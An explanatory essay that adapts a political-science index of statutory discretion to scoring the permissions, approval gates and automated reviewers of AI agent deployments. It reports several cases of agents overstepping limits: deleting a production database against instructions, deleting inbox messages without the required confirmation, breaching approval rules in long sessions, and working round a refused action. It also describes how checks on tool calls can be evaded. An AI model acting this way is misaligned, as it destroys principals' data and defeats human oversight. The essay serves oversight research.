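# Coding the constraints on AI agents with Epstein and O'Halloran's categories of statutory control

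## The Epstein and O'Halloran index and its fourteen kinds of constraint

The discretion index is a number between zero and one that expresses how much freedom a law leaves to the executive branch of government. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, two political scientists at Columbia University, devised it to study the US Congress. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), they scored 257 major federal laws from 1947 to 1992. For each law, they counted the provisions that hand a decision to the executive, then recorded which of fourteen kinds of procedural limit the law attaches to those decisions. Coders check documents against a list and don't need to know what officials want or how they reason. This makes the method attractive for AI agents, because at least part of what an agent may do is usually written down, even though nobody can reliably tell why it acts as it does.

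### Delegation, discretion and constraint

Delegation occurs when one party, the principal, lets another, the agent, make a decision on its behalf. In Epstein and O'Halloran's work, the principal is Congress and the agent is the executive, which includes the president, the departments and the regulatory agencies. Congress can set every detail of a policy itself, as it did in 1973 when it raised Social Security benefits by exactly 11 percent and left officials only to pay the money out. It can also state an aim and leave the substance to others, as it did in the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required industries to use the "best available control technology" and let the Environmental Protection Agency decide what "best" meant. Most laws fall between these extremes.

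Congress gains time and expertise by delegating, and an agency can adjust to new circumstances faster than a legislature can. But Congress also loses some control, because the agency may have its own aims or answer to a president with different aims. Bureaucratic drift is political scientists' term for the resulting gap between the policy Congress meant to enact and the policy an agency carries out. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999), a law review article on the same data, compares the choice to a firm's decision whether to make a part or buy it. Congress keeps the decisions it handles efficiently, in political terms, and delegates the ones it handles badly.

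An agent's discretion is the authority it was given minus the limits on that authority. Some earlier scholars defined discretion more broadly, as anything an agency can do without provoking the House, the Senate and the president into jointly overturning it. Epstein and O'Halloran objected that Congress often sets tighter limits in the law itself. A statute might let an agency fix farm price supports only between 60 and 90 percent of a benchmark price, and the courts would strike down anything outside that range. Their index therefore measures the freedom a law grants on paper. An agency may use less of that freedom because it fears for its next budget, but the index does not measure this.

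The limits on a grant of power can matter as much as the grant. By the late 1980s many members of Congress wanted to close surplus military bases, but none wanted to vote for a list that included a base at home. In 1988 Congress gave the choice to an independent commission of twelve. No more than half of the commission's staff could have previously worked for the Defense Department, and the savings from each closure had to exceed its costs within six years. The secretary of defense then had fifteen days to accept or reject the whole list, without amendments, and Congress had forty-five working days to pass a resolution of disapproval. If neither blocked the list, it took effect. The commission named 86 bases for closure and 54 for realignment, and the House voted down the motion to disapprove by a wide margin. A count of who decided what would show a large transfer of power to the commission,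 but it would leave out the deadlines, the cost test and the possibility of rejection. Congress might never have made the transfer without those limits.

### The fourteen categories

Epstein and O'Halloran drew up their list after reviewing the research on congressional oversight and reading the laws in their sample. The table below paraphrases their definitions. The last column gives the share of the 257 laws that contain each kind of constraint at least once, as published in the law review article.

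| Category | What the coder looks for | Share of laws |
|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking requirements | A prescribed way of making rules or deciding cases, beyond what the general Administrative Procedure Act demands | 79% |
| Reporting requirements | A specific duty to report on the agency's rulemaking | 55% |
| Time limits | A date or period after which the delegated authority lapses | 50% |
| Spending limits | A maximum sum for an activity, stated outright or set by a formula | 50% |
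| Exemptions | A group, product or interest that some part of the regulation does not reach for a given time | 46% |
| Appointment power limits | Restrictions on the executive's choice of officials, beyond the usual Senate confirmation | 32% |
| Consultation requirements | A duty to consult some other public or private party before final action | 29% |
| Appeals procedures | A route by which a party harmed by a decision can contest it | 26% |
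| Compensations | Extra time to adjust, or another concession, for a group that bears the costs | 16% |
| Legislative veto | A power of Congress to cancel an agency's regulation afterwards, on its own | 13% |
| Legislative action required | A need for Congress to approve a decision before it takes effect | 12% |
| Public hearings | An explicit duty to hold hearings | 12% |
| Executive action required | A need for the president or another agency to approve a decision before it takes effect | 11% |
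| Direct oversight | A procedure by which an outside body reviews the agency's activities, such as an audit | 7% |

The common constraints mostly shape how an agency works or cap how much it can spend and for how long. Constraints that let someone else block a particular decision are rare. Prior approval by Congress, prior approval within the executive and the legislative veto each appear in roughly one law in eight or nine. Congress evidently preferred setting terms in advance to ruling on each decision, as one would expect of a body that delegates partly to save time.

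Exemptions and compensations protect outsiders and impose no duty on the agency. They still belong on the list because they remove part of the field from the agency's reach, or settle in advance a question of fairness that it would otherwise have decided. The list catalogues what Congress happened to write between 1947 and 1992, with no deeper theory of control behind it. A researcher who started from the settings of AI agents would surely have ended up with a somewhat different list.

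A coder records each category only as present or absent, so one reporting clause counts as much as thirty, and a brief annual report counts as much as a monthly one. All fourteen categories carry the same weight, a choice Epstein and O'Halloran supported with a factor analysis, a statistical search for groupings among the categories.

### From provisions to a score

The raw material for each law was the summary published by *Congressional Quarterly*, a periodical that covers Congress. The summary breaks a law down into its major provisions. The coder marks each provision that gives the executive authority to decide something, goes through the fourteen categories, and then calculates four quantities:

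- Delegation ratio: r = provisions that delegate ÷ all major provisions
- Constraint ratio: f = categories present ÷ 14
- Effective constraints: c = r × f
- Discretion: d = r − c, which is the same as r × (1 − f)

The third line scales f by r before subtracting it from r. The 1997 manuscript of *Delegating Powers* explains the multiplication with a cup of water. Delegation fills the cup to some level, and constraints remove some of the water, but never more than delegation put in. Scaling the constraints by r keeps d between zero and one and gives every law that delegates nothing a score of zero, however many procedures it contains.

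The manuscript's worked example is the Trade Agreements Act of 1979, which wrote the results of an international round of trade negotiations into US law. Of its 59 major provisions, 24 delegate authority to the executive, so r = 24/59, or 0.407. Seven of the fourteen categories are present, so f = 0.5. Effective constraints are 0.407 × 0.5 = 0.203, and subtracting them from r leaves discretion, also 0.203. The manuscript gives about 20.5 percent, the figure you get by rounding r to 0.41 before halving it.

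For this law, simple subtraction would give 0.407 − 0.5 = −0.093, a negative amount of freedom, even though the executive clearly had some.

In the same example, an eighth category of constraint would lower d by r/14, or 2.9 percentage points. Replacing a provision that settles a matter itself with one that delegates it would raise d by 0.5/59, or about 0.8 points. One more kind of constraint therefore offsets three to four more delegated decisions. In a law that delegated only a tenth of its provisions, the same extra category would lower d by only 0.7 points. These figures follow from the formula, and nobody measured them. The formula treats each category as removing one-fourteenth of everything delegated, even if the constraint applies to only one of the 24 delegating provisions. That is probably the index's crudest assumption, and it matters more for an agent that can take a few very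 dangerous actions among many harmless ones.

Quite different laws can also have the same score. If the 1979 act had delegated only 12 of its 59 provisions and imposed none of the fourteen constraints, its discretion score would still have been 0.203. The actual act delegates twice as many provisions but imposes seven kinds of constraint. *Delegating Powers* charts such combinations as iso-discretion lines. Anyone who publishes a value of d should also report r and f.

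### Scores across the 257 laws

The sample began with a list of important postwar laws that the political scientist David Mayhew had compiled for a study of whether divided government produces less legislation. Epstein and O'Halloran added the major laws of 1991 and 1992. They dropped treaties, constitutional amendments and laws whose summaries were too thin to code.

The average law in the article has 45 major provisions, of which between 11 and 12 delegate. The mean delegation ratio is 28.4 percent, the mean constraint ratio 31.0 percent and the mean discretion score 18.3 percent; the manuscript's averages differ slightly. The article's table of averages labels the constraint ratio c, but the fourteen shares in the table above also average 31 percent, which confirms that the figure is the unscaled f. At 31 percent, a typical law contains a little over four of the fourteen kinds of constraint.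 No law contains more than twelve.

If constraints were uncorrelated with delegation, those averages would give a mean discretion of 28.4 × (1 − 0.310), or 19.6 percent. The actual mean is lower, so laws that delegate more must also tend to contain more kinds of constraint. The added constraints gave Congress some protection when it delegated more authority.

Twenty-five laws delegate nothing and score zero. They include the act that made Martin Luther King Jr.'s birthday a public holiday, which has one provision, and the Internal Revenue Code of 1954, which has 71 but delegates nothing because Congress likes to write tax law itself. Only nine laws score above 0.5. Two of them, a 1961 appropriation for inter-American programs and a 1969 amendment to the military draft, score 1.00, which means that every provision delegates and none of the fourteen constraints is present. Since a law can have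 as few as one major provision, some extreme scores may reflect brevity more than any large grant of power. The same problem will arise with an AI agent that has only two or three tools.

Keeping r and f separate helped Epstein and O'Halloran interpret change over time. Average discretion drifted downwards after the war because Congress attached more conditions to the decisions it delegated, while the average share it delegated stayed roughly level. A single score would have shown only the fall in discretion.

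The best evidence that the index measures something real is that it moves in the directions Epstein and O'Halloran's theory predicted. In their regressions, discretion is about four percentage points lower when the president's party does not control both chambers of Congress, a sizeable difference against a mean of 18. Discretion is higher in policy areas where committees hold more hearings, which they take as a sign of complexity. These results are reasonable support for the index as a whole but little evidence for the individual categories, since the total can move as predicted even if several of its components hardly constrain anyone. The coding also unavoidably involves judgement. Epstein and O'Halloran wrote systematic rules to limit this subjectivity, according to the abstract that Cambridge University Press put online in 2009 for the book's measurement chapter, *Data and Postwar Trends*.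 The book prints those rules in an appendix, with a sample coding sheet.

### AI agents and their permissions

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks, with some freedom over how it does so. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) gives a similar definition, which stresses the capacity to plan and execute complex tasks with limited human involvement. Developers build an agent around a language model, adding software that lets it break a large task into smaller ones, store and retrieve information, and call other programs. The agent can use these programs to query a search engine, open a company's private records or make a payment with a user's credentials.

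The principal of an AI agent is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and who can set its limits. The term is not meant here as a legal claim. Kolt reports that, under the leading summary of American agency law, computer programs are instruments of the people who use them and cannot be agents, though scholars dispute this. Kolt uses the vocabulary of agency law to analyse the problem without addressing its legal application, and using the index requires only this analytical sense of the term.

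Kolt discusses an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform, whether it must keep the user informed or ask for consent, and how often, and whether it may pass some of the work to other agents. A legislator drafting a statute for a new agency would face much the same questions, and would answer them with reporting requirements, required approvals and limits on appointments.

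A federal agency has no authority until a law grants it some, but software can act without such a grant. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* distinguishes capability, what a system has the technical means to do, from authority, what it has permission to do. Human officials generally understand that the first does not imply the second. In an automated system, somebody has to build in the distinction with access controls and authorization checks. Where those are missing, the system may act up to the limit of its capabilities, so an agent's principal can delegate a great deal by forgetting to set limits.

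*Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for authorization in agent systems, starts from full delegation, under which the agent acts for its principal without constraints, and then defines narrower forms. A grant can expire at a set time, pass from one agent to another only a fixed number of times, or become valid only when several principals approve it. The paper also notes that it is hard to restrict everything an agent might do, and easier to restrict the resources it can reach.

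*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) considers delegation one action at a time. It defines a "delegation envelope" as the set of actions that pass four tests, which concern the action's meaning, the evidence for it, the procedure followed and the institution's rules. The agent may act alone inside the envelope, must ask at the boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it. A second version covers cases where nobody can be certain that an action passes the tests. It sets a required probability of passing, which stays the same or rises as the action becomes more serious. The paper justifies the idea by noting that institutions already approve rules in place of individual decisions, which fits the low frequency of case-by-case approval in Epstein and O'Halloran's laws.

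An agent can use an envelope to check whether to proceed with a given payment, but a manager cannot use it to judge whether the purchasing agent has more freedom than the customer service agent, or more than it had last spring. The information needed for those comparisons is scattered. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) complain in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* that current practice buries decisions about an agent's authority in prompts, technical descriptions of tools and runtime policies. They propose a written delegation policy for each system, which would give a coder something close to a statute to read. A count in the style of Epstein and O'Halloran would make these policies comparable. It would also distinguish two easily confused changes, giving an agent more decisions and removing some of the limits on those it already had.

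No published study appears to have applied the index to AI agents. So far, researchers have instead used computers to find delegation in laws. Vannoni, Ash and Morelli (2021), in *Measuring discretion and delegation in legislative texts*, replaced hand coding with an automated analysis of sentence structure and applied it to US state laws. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2025), in *Delegation Across Democracies*, trained language models to identify delegating provisions and tested them on landmark American statutes. The closest AI work is a "user Delegation Quality Index" proposed in *Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* (2026). That index would measure how well someone has designed a delegation, whereas d measures how much freedom the delegation leaves, so a badly designed delegation can score high or low on d.

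Applying the index to AI agents requires a correspondence that Epstein and O'Halloran never proposed. The natural counterpart of a law is a deployment, meaning one agent set up for one principal and one purpose over a stated period. The counterpart of a provision is an action type, a kind of thing the agent can do, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. The delegation ratio becomes the share of action types left to the agent's decision, f keeps its denominator of fourteen, and the formulas stay the same. The coding is the difficult part, because no publication like *Congressional Quarterly* summarizes what each agent may do, so the coder has to assemble the list of action types before counting anything.

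## Deciding what to code and what counts as evidence

An AI agent's permissions differ between customers of the same product and can change in a minute, whereas a law is a finished text with a title and a date. Anyone coding an agent therefore has to decide what to score and which documents to trust before applying any of the fourteen categories.

### One deployment over one period

Much of an agent's freedom depends on choices made after the vendor ships it. Scoring products could miss these choices, though products would be the easiest thing to score because they have names and documentation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus two layers of software. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, and the scaffold gives the model its tools. The harness also includes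 the points at which a person must approve an action, so two firms can use the same model and give it very different amounts of freedom.

Settings can vary just as much within one product. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask before it edits a file or run with automatic approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, places it anywhere from the first to the fourth of five levels of autonomy, depending on the mode. A single score for Claude Code would fit few deployments, so the coder should score each one separately.

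A deployment's dates matter because its settings change. An amendment by Congress is itself a law, and Epstein and O'Halloran scored the 1969 change to the military draft separately. Someone coding agents can likewise start a new period whenever a change in tools or limits would alter an entry on the coding sheet.

The list of action types should cover everything the job involves or the tools allow, regardless of who makes the decision. Suppose a firm's purchasing agent has 20 action types. The agent decides 12 of them, and staff or fixed settings determine the other 8, so r = 12/20 = 0.60. If a second coder merges six of the delegated types, all of them payments, into one type called "make a payment", the list has 15 types with 7 delegated, and r falls to 0.47 even though the agent hasn't changed.

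Epstein and O'Halloran were partly protected from this problem because *Congressional Quarterly* had drawn up their list of provisions. For an agent, the nearest substitute is to list each operation its tools allow, such as editing, deleting, sending or paying, and to fix the list before looking at the limits. The coder should split a tool that runs arbitrary commands into the operations that matter for the deployment, such as deleting files or sending data outside the firm, because a single entry would leave out most of what the agent can do.

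### Which controls are too ordinary to count

Epstein and O'Halloran left out routine controls, such as the standard procedures of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and Senate confirmation of officials. If they had counted these, they would have found the corresponding categories in nearly every delegating law, and those categories would have done little to distinguish one law from another.

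An agent's counterpart to the 1946 act is a mixture of general law and the platform's default settings. Claude Code, for example, starts with read-only permissions, and it can write only to the folder where the user started it and that folder's subfolders. Many principals never change such defaults. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, inspected ten applications built on AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, and found that developers mostly kept its default arrangements for human oversight. One exception, Composio, consistently overrode the default that confines an agent's code to a protected container.

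The choice of baseline can change a score greatly. Suppose the purchasing agent's deployment contains seven of the fourteen categories. Three are platform defaults, one is required by a general law, and three are the firm's own additions. Counting all seven gives f = 0.50 and d = 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. Counting only the firm's additions gives f = 3/14 and d = 0.60 × 11/14 = 0.47.

Counting the shared controls can also change which of two agents on the same platform has more discretion. A second agent might decide only half of its action types and have one control added by its owner. If only owners' additions count, its discretion is 0.50 × 13/14 = 0.464, slightly below the first agent's 0.471. If the four shared controls also count, its discretion is 0.50 × 9/14 = 0.321, above the first agent's 0.300.

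The full count is the better main figure because it measures how much freedom the agent has, while a count of additions mostly measures the principal's effort. A count of additions also cannot register a principal switching off a default, as Composio's developers did, because no category can score lower than absent. If the coder records whether the vendor, the law or the principal imposed each control, readers can still calculate the count of additions. One drawback of the full count is that a vendor's update can change an agent's score while its principal does nothing, so such updates should also open a new period.

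### Instructions, settings and enforcement

The evidence comes in several forms, and each leaves something open.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent | Limits the principal has stated | Whether the agent complies |
| Permission files | Which tools run freely, need consent or fail | Who can override the file |
| Gateway rules, which check calls on their way to a tool | Limits on every call that passes through | Actions that take another route |
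| Credentials, such as keys and passwords | What outside systems will accept from the agent | What the principal wants done with that access |
| Company policy | Duties of staff, such as a monthly review | Whether anybody performs them |
| Product documentation | The controls on offer and their defaults | Which of them this deployment uses |

Instructions are often the easiest of these to obtain, but a coder who sees only the instructions will often know that a limit exists without knowing exactly what it covers. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, split the instruction files of 64 popular software projects into 2,116 statements. About 64 percent were policies, which required, forbade or put a condition on an action, and the rest described the project. Software could in principle observe compliance with 83 percent of the policies, but only 26.4 percent of these observable policies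 named every command and file that a rule would need. "Never push to main directly" meets this standard, but "Run the full test suite before committing" does not, because the reader has to know which tests the project has.

A stated limit also may not hold. An enforced constraint is one that software or another party applies whatever the agent does. An instructed constraint exists only in the agent's instructions and holds if the agent complies. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls reliance on instructed constraints "Pretty Please" enforcement and blames it for an incident in which a programming agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Access controls on the database would have blocked the command.

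Some recent tests show how often agents fail to comply. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that leading models that had a company's policy only in their instructions succeeded in all four of four attempts on about 46 to 72 percent of customer-service tasks. Not all the failures were breaches of a limit, since some occurred on tasks where the agent should have acted. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, looked only at breaches. In one of their 103 scenarios, a user asks an agent to clean an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. After much harmless conversation, the user resumes the task without repeating the rule. In the long sessions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task in breach of the rule in 12.4 percent of cases, compared with 1.0 percent when the user restated it. In short sessions, the rate was 1.0 percent either way.

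Newer models may do better, but the risk from even a low failure rate accumulates. Shen and colleagues show that if the chance of a breach is at least p at every opportunity, given no earlier breach, the chance of at least one breach in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.01 and 100 opportunities, that is at least 63 percent. A fixed minimum p is a strong assumption, because it rules out an agent whose chance of a breach keeps shrinking towards zero.

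An official can also ignore a statute, but courts can strike down a decision outside its limits, whatever the agency thinks of the law. Because another party enforces the limit, most statutory constraints are closer to enforced constraints than to instructed ones. However, a court acts only after the decision and only if someone brings a case, whereas software can stop a payment before it is sent. Still, an index that treated every instruction to an agent as a constraint would be more generous in what it counts than Epstein and O'Halloran's original. The coder should mark each entry as enforced or instructed, so that the scores can be calculated either way.

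Some controls are hard to classify. *PolicyGuard* uses a second language model to check the first one's actions. Baracaldo would call this soft enforcement, since the checker is probabilistic and offers no guarantee. Under the definition used here it counts as enforced, because it doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to comply. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly calls for rules to be enforced by entities independent of the agent. Independence can fail in less obvious ways, for instance if the checker relies on the agent's own account of what it has done. The gate in *NOMOS* (2026) avoids this by using only facts from real tool results and the user's messages.

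A control may also block one way of taking an action but miss another. Zheng and colleagues point out that a check on tool calls will miss a forbidden command inside a script that the agent wrote earlier. Before marking a limit as enforced, the coder should check whether another tool can produce the forbidden effect.

The coding sheet also needs a column for who can switch each control off. An agency cannot repeal the limits in its own statute, but many controls on AI agents are easier to remove. A user of Claude Code can turn on automatic approval. HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, requires approval by default but lets the customer change that. In the system Zheng and colleagues built, an agent can add rules for itself but can never weaken those loaded before it started. A limit that the agent can lift alone should count as instructed, even if software enforces it until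 then. Reid and colleagues stress that when agents from several organisations work together, someone outside the deploying firm may hold the power to use a control.

### Missing information

Someone inside the firm can read the settings, but an outsider has to rely on what companies publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* shows how much an outsider can learn this way. Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields for each of 30 products, using public documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers available by the end of 2025. They ran no experiments and read no source code. Companies had four weeks to correct the draft, but gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 products.

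Their method is useful because it distinguishes between kinds of gaps. Annotators entered "None found" when they found no public information, "None" when they confirmed that a feature was absent, and "Not applicable" when the field didn't fit the product. They entered "None found" for 135 of the 240 safety entries. The share was 66 percent for enterprise agents and 44 percent for chat applications.

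What they did find on human control was uneven:

- Three command-line agents ask for explicit confirmation of sensitive operations such as file edits, while four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as payments.
- Ten products show detailed traces of the agent's actions and six show summaries. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit.
- Twenty document a way to pause or stop the agent. Four that can run autonomously document none: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n.

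These counts cover what companies documented, and a product may have an undocumented stop button. A coder also cannot copy the entries into a score for a particular deployment, because for platforms the annotators described the most capable agent a customer could readily set up.

When a statute doesn't mention a constraint, that is good evidence the constraint is absent, because one that Congress didn't write doesn't bind the agency. An omission from a company's public documents is much weaker evidence. Suppose an outside coder finds five categories present, confirms that six are absent and finds nothing on the other three. With r = 0.60, discretion is 0.39 if those three are absent and 0.26 if they are all present. The coder should publish this range, because treating the unknown categories as absent could make a secretive company's agent look freer than it is, and the score would partly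 measure the company's openness instead of the agent's freedom.

Coders also need a rule for categories that don't apply to an agent. For example, an agent whose actions affect nobody outside the firm may not need an appeals procedure. Coders should count that category as absent and add a note, because dropping it would change the denominator from fourteen to thirteen and make the score harder to compare with others.

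### Reading the code

An agent's source code can supply some of the information missing from its documentation. Cihon and colleagues rated the ten AutoGen applications as lower, middle or higher on five attributes of autonomy by looking for particular settings in the code, without running the applications. One setting, for example, determines whether the agent asks for human input after every step, only about when to stop, or never. Seven of the ten applications never ask, which gave them the highest rating on that attribute. Eight got the highest rating for the range of actions their agents can take.

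Code is better evidence than a product page because it shows the setting that the software actually uses. But it may not show that several subordinate agents are working without any human input while a person is present in the main conversation. It also shows little about how an agent adapts to its users or to a changing environment. And a simple setting for human approval doesn't distinguish an agent that asks after every mouse click from one that asks only after trying several tools.

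### Agreement between coders

For the *Index*, a second annotator reviewed all 1,350 entries, and the team resolved 37 discrepancies by discussion. That rate, under 3 percent, is weak evidence of how often two people working separately would agree, because a reviewer who has already seen an answer is likely to accept it. Cihon and colleagues had three raters score the applications and reported Fleiss' kappa, which measures the raters' agreement corrected for chance.

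Cohen's kappa is the version for two coders. Suppose two people separately code the fourteen categories for ten deployments, which makes 140 decisions:

| | Coder B: present | Coder B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: present | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| Coder A: absent | 8 | 88 | 96 |
| Total | 40 | 100 | 140 |

They agree on 32 + 88 = 120 decisions, or 85.7 percent. But two people who marked categories at random, with the same frequencies, would also agree quite often. Both would mark a category present in 44/140 × 40/140 = 9.0 percent of cases and absent in 96/140 × 100/140 = 49.0 percent, which makes 58.0 percent in total. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

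κ = (0.857 − 0.580) ÷ (1 − 0.580) = 0.66

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Values above about 0.6 are commonly considered substantial agreement.

Kappa is also worth calculating for each category, because rare categories can look more reliable than they are. If each coder finds a veto in one of the ten deployments, but not the same one, they agree on eight out of ten. They would be expected to agree on 82 percent by chance, so kappa is slightly negative. Kappa is very unstable with only ten deployments, but a negative value suggests that the two coders have yet to agree on what a veto is.

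Cihon and colleagues reported an overall kappa of 0.64, close to the one in the invented example. Agreement was best on how the application coordinates its agents (0.67) and on human involvement (0.65). It was lower on the environment in which the agent runs (0.60) and on how far users can see what the agent does (0.47), and lowest on which actions it can take (0.30). Custom tools and additional frameworks made the possible actions hard to determine. Ten applications are a small sample, but the low agreement on actions is a problem for the delegation ratio, which depends entirely on a list of actions. Two coders should therefore each draft that list, settle their differences and freeze it before they code any constraints. They should then code the categories separately and calculate kappa before discussing their disagreements, because the discussion will remove most of the evidence of them.

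## Coding approval gates: required approval and consultation

Three of the fourteen categories involve another party before an agency's decision takes effect. "Legislative action required" and "executive action required" both mean that the other party must approve the decision, while "consultation" only requires the agency to hear that party, not to get its approval.

Epstein and O'Halloran thought that requiring approval within the executive restricts an agency less than requiring approval by Congress, because officials appointed by the same president tend to share preferences. Their index nevertheless weights the two equally.

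For an AI agent, the counterpart of required approval is an approval gate, where the agent must stop until someone else consents to the action. This proposed correspondence depends on whose consent the agent needs.

| Original category | Counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Legislative action required | The principal must consent before the action takes effect |
| Executive action required | Another employee or an automated reviewer must consent |
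| Consultation requirements | The agent must ask or notify someone beforehand but may act whatever the answer |

### Whose consent, and to what

A programmer who uses an agent on a personal project is its principal, so a requirement that the programmer approve a command belongs in the table's first row. In a firm, the person who clicks "approve" often has no power over the agent's limits. If a finance director sets a purchasing agent's limits and a clerk approves its orders, the clerk's approval corresponds to the category "executive action required". To classify a gate, the coder should therefore find out whether the approver can change the limits or only apply them.

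Consultation requires that the other party hear about the action early enough to respond. A message sent with or after the action belongs under reporting requirements. If the recipient's objection would stop the action, the requirement goes beyond consultation.

An action type that needs approval still counts as delegated if the agent chooses what to propose. Suppose five of the purchasing agent's 12 delegated action types need the principal's consent. Treating them as undelegated would lower r from 0.60 to 0.35 (7/20), and the same gate would lower the score again through f. With seven categories present, discretion would be 0.175 instead of 0.30. The delegated share should exclude only action types that the agent cannot take or takes only on specific orders.

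### A gate from trigger to silence

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a design for agents that manage software on Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many machines. The paper specifies the gates in detail but reports no measurements of how well the design works. The agent's requests pass through a gateway, which can allow, refuse or suspend them. What the agent may do depends on the kind of operation and on whether it takes place in development, in staging (a rehearsal copy of the live system) or in production (the live system).

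| Operation | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | automatic | automatic | automatic |
| Propose a change | automatic | automatic | automatic, but a person reviews and merges it |
| Change a running system | automatic | notify | approval |
| Delete | approval | approval | denied |

In production, the agent can read without a gate but can change a running system only through one, and deletion is not delegated. Proposals are easy to miscode because the agent can write one without asking, but the change reaches the live system only when a person accepts it. A coder who relied on the word "automatic" would miss that gate. "Notify" could mean consultation or a report, depending on when the message is sent.

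In the paper's worked example, an alert reports errors in the checkout service of a live payments system. The agent reads the logs and proposes restarting the service.

The restart request triggers the gate because the gateway's policy lists restarts as disruptive and the service is in production. The gateway suspends the request, and the agent has no control over this, so the gate is an enforced constraint. By contrast, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a gate that was only instructed. A safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from the researcher's inbox.

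The coder also needs to know what happens to an action that no rule mentions. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a pattern in which software blocks whatever matches a deny rule, allows whatever matches an allow rule, and sends everything else to a person, so unforeseen actions go through an approval gate. The sample policy that Podala Narasimha prints refuses them instead. Because it has no rule that lets an agent restart a service in development, it would refuse an action that the table above marks as automatic. The paper offers its policies only as illustrations, but real deployments could easily contain the same mismatch. In that case, the coder should follow the policy file, because the gateway applies it.

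A trigger such as "ask before anything risky" is harder to code. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that reviewers agreed only moderately on which of 125 agent actions were risky (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52). Whoever decides what counts as "risky" therefore decides which actions the gate covers, and if the agent decides, the gate is instructed.

The engineer on call who approves a request sees who made it, the reason for it, its exact arguments and a preview of the change. Many approvers see much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

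Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the display matters. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so nothing in the request looks wrong. Eighty volunteers, in four groups of 20, each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

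With a short description of the action, participants approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact arguments reduced this to 43 percent, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log reduced it to 33 percent. A fourth display presented the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps into a statement of the consequence, and participants approved 24 percent. The difference between the last two displays may be due to chance, since the interval around the adjusted difference includes zero. With the fuller displays, the median decision took 33 to 39 seconds instead of 16, and approval of harmless requests fell from 92 percent to between 86 and 88 percent.

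Approval gates differ in whether consent covers only the action under review. In the Kubernetes design, software ties each approval to a hash, a short code computed from the tool and its arguments, so consent to one restart cannot authorize another. The approval also expires. Hossain and colleagues want a new check if the arguments change after the review. A hash of the command alone would not be enough for the setup script, because someone could change the script without changing the command.

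Approval does not override other limits. After the engineer consents, the Kubernetes server checks the request again under its own rules, which forbid agents from scaling a service to zero replicas.

**Refusal and silence.** A refusal may block only one way of reaching an outcome. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach and the interviewee didn't know whether it was still within the boundary. If nobody answers a request, the gateway keeps it suspended and the restart doesn't happen. Other systems could treat an hour's silence as consent, so that the action goes ahead unless someone objects, as the 1988 list of base closures did. The coder should then record a power to cancel instead of a required approval.

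### Automated reviewers

Anthropic and Cursor now have a language model review their programming agents' actions by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for individual and team plans from 14 August, and Cursor has made its version the default for new users.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the procedure. Fixed rules allow harmless operations, such as reading files and editing inside the project, and a Claude model reviews the rest. This reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software consults the user, or ends the run if no user is available.

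Cursor's reviewer is a small model that can open files before it decides whether to allow an action. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews and that the user is interrupted at least once in about 7 percent of conversations. They also ran the same cases repeatedly, because a reviewer that allows an action six times and blocks it four times usually has an unclear policy.

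A reviewer that can block an action is coded as "executive action required." A fixed rule is not, because software applies it without anyone consenting to the action. A rule that denies a type of action removes that type from the delegated share, while a rule that allows it leaves it delegated without a gate.

The change of default shows a weakness in the index. Claude Code previously asked the user about each action by default, so a coder would have marked the principal's consent as present. Under the new default, the coder would add "executive action required" because of the reviewer, and would still mark the principal's consent because the user remains the fallback. Measured discretion therefore falls by r/14, even though the user now approves far fewer actions.

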